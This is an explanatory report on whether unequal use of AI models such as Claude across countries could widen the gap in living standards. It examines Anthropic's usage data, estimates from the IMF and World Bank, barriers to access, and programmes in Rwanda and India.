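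McCrory's message had also changed, from a remark about whole countries in January to advice for individual workers. "You can develop skills that make you better at getting value out of Claude", he told Axios, or out of any other large language model.

Axios covered the gap between countries in one sentence and got it wrong. It wrote that inequality had persisted "in the 20 higher-income countries with the most Claude use", but Anthropic's finding was about inequality between those countries and the rest of the world.

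The subject came up again in April at the Spring Meetings of the International Monetary Fund, where McCrory spoke on a panel about AI and global resilience. Central Banking's *Global AI imbalances expected to hit emerging markets hardest* reported a concern from the meetings that unequal adoption could hurt jobs, wages and tax revenues most in emerging markets. This added possible losses to January's worry that poorer countries would miss out on gains. McCrory told the meetings that AI's effects also depend on "policy and societal responses".

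### A company that measures its own market

Anthropic sells the product it is measuring. Its warning that countries with low use could fall behind also gives those countries a reason to use more Claude, and McCrory's remark about market forces implies that governments should help raise adoption.

In its brief on India, Anthropic wrote that the contrast between the country's high total use and its low use per head "points to significant opportunities to increase adoption". One section is headed "India is among the leading countries in global AI adoption", which is true only of total use. When it opened its Bengaluru office on 16 February, Anthropic (2026) called India its second-largest market for Claude.ai and announced partnerships in business, education and agriculture.

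Gizmodo saw the same conflict of interest but treated the warning as a confession rather than a sales pitch. If Anthropic fears that it is helping to build "the inequality machine", Gizmodo asked, why does it keep building it? Neither reading affects whether the warning is true, but Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check the evidence independently.

Anthropic publishes data that makes some of that checking possible. McCrory told Axios in September that the aim was to give policymakers, researchers and the public enough data "so that the benefits of AI are broadly felt". Strauss used the data to challenge Anthropic's claims about income, and commended the company for providing a public service it didn't have to provide. Fan and Nguyen based their IMF working paper on five rounds of the same data. Anthropic has also published results that make its product look less impressive.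 In the January report, it lowered its estimate of the gain in American productivity growth by a third or more after counting failed tasks.

The published data are much better for testing claims about who uses Claude than claims about who gets richer. Without country figures for the API, outsiders can't see where businesses have built Claude into their work. National averages are also of little use for studying the poorest people in any country. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, has proposed that AI companies release statistics designed for that purpose, and the first question on its list is whether the world's poorest people use AI at all.

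## Would unequal use widen the gap in living standards?

Unequal use of AI could widen the income gap between rich and poor countries, but nobody has measured this yet. By rough calculations from the available estimates, AI could leave the ratio of rich countries' incomes to poor countries' incomes 1% to 9% higher after ten years than it would otherwise be. That would slow the progress of poorer countries that are catching up, but reverse it only for those that were barely gaining.

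### The argument in five steps

McCrory warned in January that living standards could diverge if productivity gains arise where people adopt AI early. Five things have to be true for that to happen.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| People in rich countries use AI more | Strong, and not only for Claude |
| The difference lasts | Moderate: the gap in Claude use had not narrowed by February 2026 |
| Using AI raises productivity | Good for single tasks, weak for whole economies |
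| The gains stay in the countries where people use AI | Very little |
| The gains outweigh poorer countries' faster growth | Mostly against, for countries that are growing much faster |

Anthropic's country data measure only how unequal Claude use is and whether the gap lasts. Strauss noted that the January report gave no country estimates of productivity, wages or growth, and the March and June reports give none either.

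Strauss also doubts that chat data could substitute for them. Strauss writes that economists expect new technology to reach the economy mainly through firms' investment, while the country figures come from a consumer product. Millions of people in a country could ask Claude for recipes and homework help without its firms producing any more.

### How much could AI add to productivity?

Anthropic has estimated productivity gains only for the United States. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) developed the method in *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, starting from Claude's estimates of how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without AI. By those estimates, the average task would have taken about 1.4 hours without AI, and Claude cut the time by about 80%.

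To turn these savings into a figure for the whole economy, they used a standard formula:

> gain in labour productivity = sum over all tasks of (the task's share of US wages × log of the speed-up)

Suppose a task accounts for 1% of all US wages, and AI makes it five times as fast. The natural log of 5 is about 1.6, so this task adds about 1.6% to productivity. Tamkin and McCrory counted no gain for tasks that didn't appear in the conversations, added up the gains from the rest and spread the total over ten years. This gave an extra 1.8 percentage points of productivity growth a year, enough to double the US rate since 2019. The total gain would be the same if AI made tasks worth about 11% of all US wages five times as fast.

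Claude's time estimates are better than guesses but far from exact. On 1,000 real software tasks, their rank correlation with the time developers took was 0.44, where 1 would be a perfect match, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. The estimates also leave out the time people spend checking and correcting Claude's work after the conversation ends. Tamkin and McCrory note that controlled trials have usually found smaller savings, of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and in one case a loss of time. If AI saved 40% of the time on the same tasks instead of 80%, the 1.8 points would fall to about 0.6.

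In the January report, Anthropic repeated the calculation with a larger sample and looked at the common objections that Claude often fails and that speeding up part of a job may not help much if the rest takes as long as before.

| Assumption | Based on Claude.ai | Based on the API |
|---|---|---|
| Every task succeeds | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Savings shrink in line with the failure rate | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Tasks that AI doesn't speed up are bottlenecks | 0.9 | 0.7 |
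| Both failures and bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Workers can shift towards the tasks AI speeds up | 2.2 | 2.6 |

(Extra percentage points of US productivity growth a year. Where Anthropic gives only a range, the API figure is taken to be the one further from 1.8, because Anthropic found that the API result reacts more strongly to these assumptions.)

A simple adjustment for failure multiplies 1.8 by the share of tasks at which Claude judged it had succeeded. That share was 67% on Claude.ai, which gives 1.2, and 49% on the API, which gives 0.9. The API result is close to Anthropic's figure of 1.0, which weights each task separately.

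Bottlenecks are easier to see in a single job. Suppose a teacher spends a fifth of the week preparing lessons, and AI makes preparation five times as fast. The basic formula gives a gain of 38%, because it assumes that more preparation can partly make up for the unchanged hours in the classroom. In Anthropic's bottleneck case, the gain is only 19%, the gain from doing the same work in 84% of the time.

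The 1.8 estimate also depends on how Anthropic treats rare tasks. In the January sample, Anthropic counted only tasks with at least 200 conversations, a cut-off it chose because doing so reproduced the earlier result. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have given about 5 points a year. The second estimate of 1.8 therefore does not independently confirm the first.

Economists disagree just as widely. *The Global Impact of AI* (Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues, 2025), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, compares two forecasts of how much AI will raise US total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. Daron Acemoglu expects a gain of about 0.7% over ten years, while Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expect 6.8%. Anthropic's estimate of 1.8 percentage points a year corresponds to about 11% on this measure, or about 6%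 after adjusting for failed tasks at the rate seen in API use. Anthropic's figures are based on the models of November 2025, and AI has become much more capable since then, so the adjustment for failed tasks is probably too large now.

Tamkin and McCrory's assumption that the whole US economy adopts AI matters more for inequality between countries, because it means their result doesn't depend on how much Americans use AI today. If they made the same assumption about Nigeria, any difference between the two countries' results would come from the jobs people do there, not from unequal use. The US estimate suggests how large the gains from AI could be, but it isn't evidence that countries with heavier use grow faster.

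Evidence from workplaces is mixed. In the June survey, 86% of the Claude users Anthropic questioned said AI had made them faster, and 69% said it had improved the quality of their work. But Fan and Nguyen cite a 2026 survey by Ivan Yotzov and colleagues in which most firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia reported no measurable effect on productivity so far. Both findings can be true, because when an employee finishes a memo in ten minutes instead of an hour, the firm produces more only if the employee does something useful with the time saved.

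### What unequal gains would do to incomes

Two invented countries can illustrate how much a difference in productivity growth would matter. Income per head is $60,000 in the rich country and $6,000 in the poor one, a ratio of 10. AI adds 1.0 percentage point a year to growth in the rich country, in line with Anthropic's lower estimate, which accounts for failed tasks. It adds 0.1 point in the poor country, on the assumption that people there use AI a tenth as much and gain in proportion.

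- After ten years, AI has raised the rich country's income by 1.01^10, or about 10.5%.
- It has raised the poor country's income by 1.001^10, or about 1%.
- The income ratio is therefore 1.105 ÷ 1.010 = 1.094 times what it would have been, or about 9% higher.

Whether the countries move apart depends on how fast they would have grown without AI.

| Poor country's lead in growth without AI | Income ratio after ten years without AI | With AI |
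|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| 1 point a year | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 2 points a year | 8.2 | 9.0 |

A poor country that grows 2 points faster still catches up, but AI cancels almost half of its progress. At that pace, the time it needs to halve the income ratio rises from 35 years to more than 60. The break-even point is a lead of about 0.9 points a year. Below that, the countries diverge. (The gap in dollars grows in every row of the table, because even slow growth on $60,000 is worth more than fast growth on $6,000.)

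Many poorer countries have been growing faster than rich ones. According to the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, catch-up growth has become stronger since the late 1980s, and since 2000 poorer countries as a group have been closing the gap. But this average trend may not hold for a particular country. If a country is growing no faster than the rich world, unequal gains from AI would push it further behind from the start.

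The illustration's weakest assumption is that gains are proportional to use. People probably start with the tasks where AI helps most, so the tenth conversation of the week may be worth less than the first. In that case, a country with a tenth of the use would get more than a tenth of the gain.

### The value of the time people save

The closest thing to a country-by-country estimate comes from Fan and Nguyen, who put a price on the time AI saves:

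> value of time saved = number of conversations × hours saved per conversation × hourly wage

Fixing and changing software, for example, makes up 4.3% of the conversations that Anthropic's system could classify in February 2026. Fan and Nguyen estimate that people have 800 million conversations a week across all AI products, so about 34 million of them are about this task. Each saves 3.24 hours, by Claude's estimate. At the US wage of about $51 an hour for computing work, the time saved is worth $5.6 billion a week, or $293 billion a year.

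For their main result, they use each country's own wages. Across 86 countries, the time saved is worth about $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4% of GDP. The differences between income groups are very large:

| Income group | Value of time saved, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| High | 4.2% |
| Middle | about 0.6% |
| Low | 0.1% |

High-income countries account for 96% of the total. If all the saved time turned into extra output, the income ratio between high-income and low-income countries would be about 4% higher than without AI. Fan and Nguyen caution that saved time doesn't automatically become output, and they don't subtract the cost of AI or the effect of lost jobs.

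These percentages mostly reflect the gap in use. Wages are roughly proportional to GDP per head, so they largely cancel out when Fan and Nguyen divide by GDP. The percentages therefore depend mainly on how often people in each country use Claude, and for which tasks. The paper puts a value on unequal use, but it can't confirm that unequal use leads to unequal incomes.

The total is also very uncertain. The figure of 800 million conversations comes from dividing an estimated 200 million for Claude by an assumed market share of 25%. With other plausible assumptions, the total ranges from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion. Fan and Nguyen apply the same share everywhere, which exaggerates the gap if people in poorer countries are more likely to choose another product.

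They also count every conversation that matches a work task, even if nobody was working. When Claude helps a student with coursework, for instance, the calculation includes about 2.5 hours of saved labour in education. Coursework makes up more of the use in poorer countries, so this probably inflates those countries' figures. Leaving out business use through the API also makes poorer countries look better by comparison if, as seems likely, rich countries have most of it. Fan and Nguyen put the value of time saved through Anthropic's API at roughly $1.1 trillion a year.

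Fan and Nguyen's concentration index shows that the time saved is mainly in well-paid occupations, especially in poorer countries. In Uganda and Cambodia, nearly all of it is in a small group of professional jobs, but it is spread more widely in Australia and Britain. Even in the United States, professionals are 23% of workers but account for 84% of the time saved.

This limits how much AI can raise average incomes in a poor country. Fewer than 5% of workers in Tanzania are professionals. If AI made only these workers 20% more productive, and they earned four times the average wage, the country's total labour income would rise by at most about 4%. The same gain for American professionals would raise total US labour income by more, because they are a far larger share of workers, even though their pay is much closer to the national average. Fan and Nguyen also leave open whether workers or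 their employers would keep the money.

### Modelling growth by country

Cerutti and colleagues take a different approach. They don't use data on AI use at all, but start from how well each economy is placed to benefit and simulate ten years of growth. They begin with an assumed productivity gain for a benchmark country and scale it for each region:

> region's productivity gain = benchmark gain × relative preparedness × relative exposure × access

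Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a region can get the technology freely and 0.5 if it faces restrictions, for example on advanced chips. Exposure is the share of workers in occupations that AI could affect strongly. It is as high as 60% in advanced economies, 42% in emerging markets and 26% in low-income countries. The OECD paper *AI and the Global Productivity Divide* (2025) gives a similar reason for expecting smaller gains in poorer countries, which have few of the knowledge-intensive services where AI helps most.

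| Region | Extra GDP after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging markets in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging markets in Asia and the former Soviet Union | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

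(The table leaves out a small group of remaining countries, with gains of 2.2% and 0.7%.)

Cerutti and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on growth could be more than twice as large in advanced economies as in low-income countries, but both effects are small. In the high case, GDP rises by 5.4% in the United States and 2.7% in low-income countries over ten years, which increases the ratio between them by about 2.6%. A low-income country could offset that by growing about a quarter of a percentage point faster each year.

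The different estimates can be compared by asking what each would do to an income ratio of 10, if nothing else changed.

| Basis | Gain in the rich country | Gain in the poor country | A ratio of 10 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration with 1.0 and 0.1 points a year | 10.5% | 1.0% | 10.9 |
| Fan and Nguyen, if all saved time became output | 4.2% | 0.1% | 10.4 |
| Cerutti and colleagues, high case with restricted access | about 5.4% | about 1.7% | 10.4 |
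| Cerutti and colleagues, high case | 5.4% | 2.7% | 10.3 |
| Cerutti and colleagues, low case | 1.8% | 0.9% | 10.1 |

The IMF modelling uses a much smaller productivity gain than Anthropic does. Even in its high case, US total factor productivity rises by only 4.3% in ten years, against Anthropic's 11%. If the high case were scaled up to Anthropic's figure, the income ratio would rise by 6% or 7% instead of 2.6%. If AI turns out to be far more powerful than either group assumed, the gap could grow by much more.

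Poorer countries gain less in these simulations because Cerutti and colleagues assume that lower preparedness and exposure reduce the gain. The simulations show how large the divergence would be if that assumption is right, but they don't test it. Cerutti and colleagues describe the results as scenarios rather than firm estimates.

The model's results offer some evidence on whether the gains from AI stay in the countries where it is used. The assumed productivity boost in each sector is less than half as large in low-income countries as in the United States, yet their GDP rises half as much as American GDP. This is probably because the model links the regions through trade and investment. When Americans become richer, they buy more from abroad, and some of the benefit reaches countries where hardly anyone uses AI.

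Changes in exchange rates could pass a little more of the gains to poorer countries. Cerutti and colleagues expect AI to make services such as health care and education cheaper to provide in rich countries, which they expect to weaken the dollar somewhat against poorer countries' currencies. The income gap measured at market exchange rates would then widen less than it does in the GDP figures.

### Does an early start reinforce itself?

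A small annual difference becomes large if it lasts. The gap in the illustration grows by about 9% in a decade, but to nearly 2.5 times its original size in a century. So it matters a great deal whether countries that start late can catch up in their use of AI or fall further behind.

In its March report, Anthropic gave a reason to fear that unequal use will widen the gap in living standards. If using AI well takes skill, and people gain that skill through practice, the benefits of early adoption "may be self-reinforcing". Its evidence is that people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded 3 to 5 percentage points more often than newer users, depending on whether Anthropic accounted for the task and other differences.

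Experienced users do better in the comparison, but this may be because people who signed up early were more skilled from the start. The schooling needed to understand a user's prompts rises by almost a year for each year since sign-up, and practice with a chatbot alone is unlikely to explain that increase.

People who got poor results and quit could account for part of the difference. Suppose half of all new users succeed 60% of the time and the other half 70%, for an average of 65%. If half of the less successful group gives up within six months, the average among those who remain rises by almost 2 points, to about 66.7%, even if nobody has learned anything.

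Comparing people on the same task doesn't solve this, because a programmer and a beginner can bring Claude the same task and still differ in skill. A better test would follow the same people from their first week and include those who stop using Claude. Anthropic acknowledges both problems and expects to separate learning from selection better as it collects more data.

Even if practice explains the whole difference, the effect on a country's income would be modest. With an average success rate of 67%, another 4 percentage points means about 6% more successful tasks, which is far smaller than the tenfold gap in use. Under Anthropic's method of adjusting for failure, that increase would raise the estimated US productivity gain from 1.2 points a year to less than 1.3.

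New users can learn too, so somebody in Lagos who starts a year after somebody in London can reach six months' experience a year later. An early start would give a lasting advantage only if experienced users kept improving faster than newcomers, or used their lead to build something that latecomers couldn't easily copy. Firms that reorganise their work around AI might do that, but the success rates of individual chat users aren't evidence of it.

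### How poorer countries could lose without using less AI

The UNDP also expects incomes to diverge, and unequal use is only one of its reasons. It compares AI with the Industrial Revolution. In 1800 most countries were poor and the income gap between regions was small, but by 1900 the industrial powers were far ahead in income and life expectancy. Michael Muthukrishna, a professor at the London School of Economics, was the principal author of UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence*, according to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025).

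UNDP divides the danger into two gaps. The "capability gap" is the difference in countries' ability to develop and use AI. In Asia and the Pacific, six economies together have more than 3,000 newly funded AI firms, while about a quarter of the region's people are offline. The "vulnerability gap" concerns AI's harms, which UNDP expects to fall hardest on the people least prepared for them. UNDP cites job losses and the risk that countries with weak power grids will host data centres for foreign companies but keep little of the profit.

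The evidence for the capability gap is good, but it covers readiness for AI rather than gains in wealth. The evidence for the vulnerability gap is thinner. UNDP reports that 4.7% of women's jobs are highly exposed to automation, compared with 2.4% of men's, and that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations has fallen by about 5%. Neither finding compares poor countries with rich ones. AI affects more jobs in rich countries by the exposure measure that Cerutti and colleagues use.

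The historical comparison also has limits. To industrialise, a country needed factories, machines and fuel supplies, which took decades to build up. A person with a phone and an internet connection can use the same AI model in Dhaka as in Denver. But companies in a few countries own most of the models, chips and data centres, so part of what users everywhere pay for AI will go to those countries.

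The Center for Global Development agrees that richer countries are better equipped for AI and better able to support workers who lose their jobs. It adds that AI could undermine poor countries' traditional way of growing richer, selling goods and services made with cheap labour. If machines can sew shirts or answer customers' calls, low wages are less of an advantage. It cites an estimate that automation could eliminate as many as 60% of jobs in Bangladesh's garment industry by 2030, and sees a similar threat to call centres and IT services in India and the Philippines.

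A country could lose income because of AI even if its people used it as much as anyone. India's software workers are already heavy users of Claude. If their foreign clients need fewer programmers because of AI, India's use could rise while its export income falls. The gap in living standards would then widen even as the gap in use narrowed, and Anthropic's Usage Index would not show the lost income.

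Unequal use could plausibly widen the gap in living standards, but no such trend has been observed so far. The estimate for Bangladesh covers automation in general, including robots unrelated to chatbots. Cheaper programming might also lead clients to order more software, which would help Indian firms that use AI well.

### How AI could narrow the gap

In several experiments, AI helped less skilled workers most. Fan and Nguyen cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, in which an AI assistant raised productivity at a call centre by 15% on average and by more among less experienced staff. In another experiment, by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, ChatGPT cut the time people needed for writing tasks by 40%, and weaker writers improved the most. If the same held between countries, people in poorer countries would gain more each time they used AI.

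That step has two difficulties. First, the experiments compared people doing the same job with the same equipment, and a farmer in Uganda is in a different position from a new recruit at a call centre. Second, the extra gain would have to be very large. If people in a country use AI a tenth as much, each use would have to be worth ten times as much, relative to their incomes, for the country to keep up. Anthropic's estimated speed-up for India is bigger than the world average, but only 15 times compared with 12.

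The case is stronger for services that poor countries lack. LSE mentions virtual tutors for remote schools and help with diagnosis in understaffed clinics. The Center for Global Development adds advice that helps small farmers raise their yields. A patient in a rich country who asks an AI model about a rash could usually have seen a doctor instead, but for a patient more than a day's travel from the nearest doctor, the model's answer may be the only medical advice they get.

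Measures based on wages leave out most of this benefit. Fan and Nguyen value each hour saved at the local wage, so an hour of a Tanzanian nurse's time counts for far less than a Danish nurse's. But a correct diagnosis can save a life in either country. Living standards include health and education as well as income, and AI could bring countries closer together in health and education while their incomes moved apart.

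Cheaper services can also raise living standards without raising GDP. In Anthropic's June survey of Claude users, 27% said AI had saved them money on services they would otherwise have bought. Someone who drafts a contract with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer is better off, though measured output may fall. People who could never afford a lawyer gain a service they didn't have before, and there are more such people in poor countries.

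Free and cheap models make these benefits more likely to reach people outside rich countries. Cerutti and colleagues point to DeepSeek, whose developers built an advanced model for much less than their rivals spent, as a sign that countries without the best chips can still make progress. They compare DeepSeek with M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile payment service, which brought banking to people who had never lived near a bank branch. Competition from free models also limits what AI companies can charge, which leaves more of the value with users wherever they live.

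Nobody has yet shown effects like these across a whole country. The Center for Global Development writes that it "remains to be seen" whether AI's improvements to farming, schooling and health care will together change national economies. Most of these benefits also depend on people in poor countries using AI much more than they do now.

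## What holds back use in poorer countries, and would access alone close the gap?

In the poorest countries, most people can't use AI because they lack reliable internet. But people there who are online still use it less than internet users in rich countries, so better connections would probably narrow the gap without closing it. It is less clear what else would help, because programmes so far have mostly reported how many people they reached and rarely what those people gained.

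At the end of Anthropic's January report, Appel and colleagues wrote that "expanding access alone will not suffice" and that lower-income economies in particular need to develop the "human capital", meaning skills and education, to use AI effectively. Their main evidence was that sophisticated prompts get sophisticated replies, but this doesn't show that the replies are more useful.

A better argument for the claim is that anyone online in a country where Anthropic offers Claude can already use it for free, yet average use per head is about ten times as high in high-income countries as in poorer ones. Making a chatbot free is clearly not enough to close the gap. This doesn't prove that a lack of skills explains the gap, though, because a free chatbot doesn't help someone who can't afford mobile data.

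### The World Bank's four requirements

Mahler and colleagues at the World Bank list four things that countries need to benefit fully from AI.

| Requirement | Situation in low-income countries |
|---|---|
| Reliable, affordable internet | 5 GB of mobile data costs more than 15% of the average person's budget |
| Local data | AI developers have little text in many local languages, while English accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses |
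| Digital skills | Fewer than 5% of people had basic digital skills in 2023 |
| Computing power | These countries have less than 0.1% of the world's data centre capacity |

UNDP has a similar list, with regulation in place of local data.

The cost of mobile data is a serious barrier in low-income countries. People there spend about 60% of their budget on food, and in a World Bank analysis, Mahler and colleagues calculate that a 5 GB package would take nearly half of what remains. This applies if each person buys a package, but a family of five sharing one would spend only about 3% or 4% of its budget on it. Chatting by text also needs far less than 5 GB, since a 500-word answer contains only about 3 kilobytes of text. The price of data therefore does more to keep people offline altogether than to stop those already online from asking Claude a question.

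The figure for digital skills is hard to separate from access because it counts people who use basic digital devices and services, such as email, web search and online payments. Someone who could quickly learn to send an email but has no phone counts as unskilled. If data became cheaper, measured skills would probably rise even without training.

Computing power is the least likely of the four to limit use. The United States has 20,000 times as many servers per head as low-income countries, but a teacher in Kigali can use Claude running on a server in another country. Mahler and colleagues also note that countries can buy computing power across borders. A shortage of data centres affects who earns money from AI more than who can use it.

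### What a subscription costs

Claude Pro, the basic paid plan, cost $20 a month in the United States in 2025, or $240 a year. At that price, a year's subscription would cost about 2.6% of GDP per working-age person in South Africa, which is $9,273 according to the figures Strauss used, and 0.6% in Poland. It would cost 22% in the poorest countries in Anthropic's comparison, where GDP per working-age person is about $1,100.

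Most people's income is lower than GDP per working-age person, so a subscription takes a larger share of it. Most people in the poorest countries can't afford one at this price, and for many in South Africa it is a noticeable expense. Because there is a free plan, the price probably affects how much people use Claude more than whether they use it at all. This could help explain why the gap in conversations is much wider than the gap in the number of AI users.

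### Languages

The Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language* estimates that leading AI models work well in only a small percentage of the world's 7,000 languages. For the other languages, developers have less text to train models on and fewer tests for finding where a model fails. People who speak those languages may get less accurate answers, which is dangerous if the question is about medicine.

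A small percentage of the world's 7,000 languages can still cover most of its people, because many languages have few speakers. The country figures also suggest that language alone doesn't determine use. Georgia's use per head in August 2025 was close to Sweden's, and Israel's was the highest in the world, though neither Georgian nor Hebrew is a major world language. Use is low in Nigeria, Ghana and Rwanda, even though English is an official language in all three.

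But an official language isn't necessarily one that most people speak well. A programmer in Lagos can work with Claude in English, while a farmer who speaks only Hausa depends on how well Claude handles Hausa. Language may therefore explain differences in AI use within a country better than differences between countries.

### Which barrier matters most, and where?

We can roughly estimate how much of the gap comes from internet access by combining UNDP's figure for AI use in many low-income countries, Microsoft's figure for the Global North in late 2025, and the estimates of internet access that Misra and colleagues cite.

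| | Low-income countries | Global North | North compared with low-income |
|---|---|---|---|
| People online | 27% | 90% | 3.3 times |
| Share of those online who use AI | 19% | 27% | 1.5 times |
| Share of all people who use AI | 5% | 25% | 5 times |

If internet access in low-income countries rose to the North's level, and newly connected people used AI at the same rate as those already online, the share of people using AI would rise from 5% to about 17%, closing more than half of the gap. The true effect would probably be smaller, because people still offline are likely to be poorer and less educated. The inputs are also approximate, especially the 5%. But the calculation gives a good reason to prioritize internet access in the poorest countries.

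A lack of internet access can't explain why people online in poorer countries use AI so much less often. Even if the World Bank's estimate of a nearly fiftyfold gap in ChatGPT visits per internet user is several times too high, something other than a missing connection must account for most of the gap. Possible causes include a lack of skills, expensive data, shared phones and AI's weak performance in local languages, though the last three are partly problems of access.

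People's jobs may matter as much as any of these. Mahler and colleagues report that IT workers and teachers account for nearly three-quarters of AI use in middle-income countries, while use in high-income countries is spread across many more occupations. UNDP estimates that 88% of jobs in India are informal, meaning they lack formal contracts or protection. A street vendor with a good phone, a fast connection and training in prompting still has few tasks that a chatbot can speed up.

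The three-quarters figure probably overstates the role of teachers. In Anthropic's data, the education category is largely help with coursework. If the World Bank used the same labels, many of the people counted as teachers are students. Use would still be concentrated in a few groups, but the figure would be weaker evidence about jobs.

Access also varies within countries. UNDP estimates that smartphone ownership in South Asia is as much as 40% lower among women than among men. For a woman without a phone, access is the main barrier even if her country has good mobile coverage.

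Mahler and colleagues recommend working on the four requirements while also developing "Small AI", simple applications that run on an ordinary phone with little or no connection. A farmer, for example, can photograph a diseased plant and the phone will identify the problem without sending the picture anywhere. Such applications avoid much of the cost of data and require no skill in writing prompts. Even useful ones would not raise a country's Usage Index, because the index counts only conversations with Claude.

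### Can countries raise use before they get richer?

Strauss argues that middle-income countries can raise AI use without first getting richer, but suggests that low-income countries may need economic development first.

The data support the idea that use can rise without economic growth. If income per head grows by 4% a year, it doubles in about 18 years, and the slope Strauss found for middle-income countries predicts that use would then be only 1.4 times as high. Actual use changes much faster. Indonesia's score rose by a third between August and November 2025, when its income can't have changed much. Strauss's method puts Indonesia in the low-income group, so this rise is also a reason to doubt that poorer countries have to wait for development. But this is only one country over one quarter, and the rise may not last.

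Strauss's specific remedies, such as education, better internet access and English, have much less support because the regressions didn't include them. The case for education relies on Anthropic's finding that use is higher where people write more sophisticated prompts, but Anthropic measures the reading level of the prompts, not how much schooling people in a country have had. A country whose Claude users are mainly university students could score highly even if most of its children leave school early.

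A better test would compare countries with similar incomes before and after one of them made a large change, such as sharply cutting the price of mobile data. Strauss's remedies are sensible, and most would be worth having for other reasons, but a government can't use these data to decide which one to fund first.

### Rwanda

Anthropic's programme in Rwanda combines access with training. Anthropic (2025) announced it in November 2025 with the Rwandan government and ALX, a company that trains young Africans for technology jobs. ALX's students get Chidi, a learning companion built on Claude that guides them with questions instead of giving direct answers. Up to 2,000 Rwandan teachers and a group of civil servants learn to use AI in their work. ALX says they take its AI Career Essentials course.

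Anthropic designed the programme around its adoption curve, in which use starts with coursework and later broadens. Participants first learn to use AI, and some graduates then get a year of Claude Pro, which Anthropic hopes will help them move to a wider range of uses. Bizcommunity reported that the government provides access to schools but makes no financial commitment, and TechArena (2025) reported that Anthropic pays to run the model.

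In the first two weeks, students had more than 1,100 conversations and nearly 4,000 learning sessions with Chidi, and nine in ten users reported a good experience. ALX reaches more than 200,000 students, so that is about one conversation for every 180 students. Use may have grown a great deal since then, but these early results measure only use and satisfaction, not whether anyone learned more.

Rwanda's education minister promised to judge the programme by "measurable improvements". In February 2026, Anthropic and the government signed a three-year agreement that extended the work to health and public services. The agreement also confirmed 2,000 Claude Pro licences for educators and the use of the learning companion in eight African countries. Anthropic's announcement included no results for pupils' learning, teachers' workload or participants' earnings.

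The programme is too small to move Rwanda much in the country comparison. Fan and Nguyen estimate that people have about 200 million conversations a week with Claude. Rwanda has roughly 8 million working-age people, so it would need about 420,000 of those conversations to score 1 on the Usage Index. If 2,000 teachers each had ten a week, Rwanda's score would rise by about 0.05. Conversations with Chidi would probably add nothing, because it appears to run on the API, which the country figures leave out.

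Even good results would not show whether access or skills mattered more, because the same people receive both. Rwanda could find out by giving some teachers only the licence, some only the training and some both, then comparing their pupils' progress. According to MIT RAISE, a separate national training scheme reached 5,000 teachers in its first round. It might provide a useful comparison if its organisers measured the same outcomes.

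### India and free subscriptions

In India, Anthropic has focused more on people who already use AI. It described its Bengaluru office as a way to support the country's developers and start-ups, though it has also announced partnerships in education and agriculture. Since software makes up nearly half of India's Claude use, more support for programmers could raise the country's score without bringing in many new kinds of users. Anthropic has not published a measure of the office's effect.

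From 4 November 2025, OpenAI offered people in India a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid plan. Anthropic began collecting its November sample nine days later and found that India's Claude score had fallen since August. The free offer may have drawn some people away from Claude, but many other things could have lowered the score. If the offer did contribute, Anthropic's data would show India's use falling just as more people there gained access to a better AI model.

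Free subscriptions for everyone would be very expensive at normal prices. In September 2026, the Gates Foundation pledged $1 billion to expand access to AI (ABC News, *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality; pledges $1B to expand access*, 2026). That would buy a year of Claude Pro at $240 per person for about 4 million people, fewer than one in a thousand of the world's working-age population. The same money could reach many more people through shared tools for clinics and schools or better data in neglected languages.

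### Anthropic's commitments on shared benefits

One of the five goals in Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report*, published in October 2026, is that "AI's benefits are shared by everyone". The company explains this as benefits that reach people everywhere and opportunities that are widely distributed. That wording includes no target or date for judging success.

The foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives examples from poor countries of how a few users could help many other people. In Burkina Faso, a team working with the International Rescue Committee used Claude to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards. The dashboards showed a spike of 25,000 pneumonia cases, and showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. The World Health Organization's Africa office now produces its report on an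 Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day.

Such projects could do a lot of good while barely changing a country's use per head. The measured time saving on the Ebola report was a benefit to the office's staff, and the foreword doesn't say whether the dashboards led to better treatment or safer births. Anthropic's *Beneficial Deployments* describes the company's free and discounted access for partners and its support for teachers in 63 countries, and says that many of the effects "will take time to materialize".

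Much more money may follow. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares to a new fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board can add another 2% each time the company's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. Anthropic says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay "specific populations" directly. Its main example is helping workers whose jobs AI disrupts, and it has not promised any particular portion of the fund to poorer countries.
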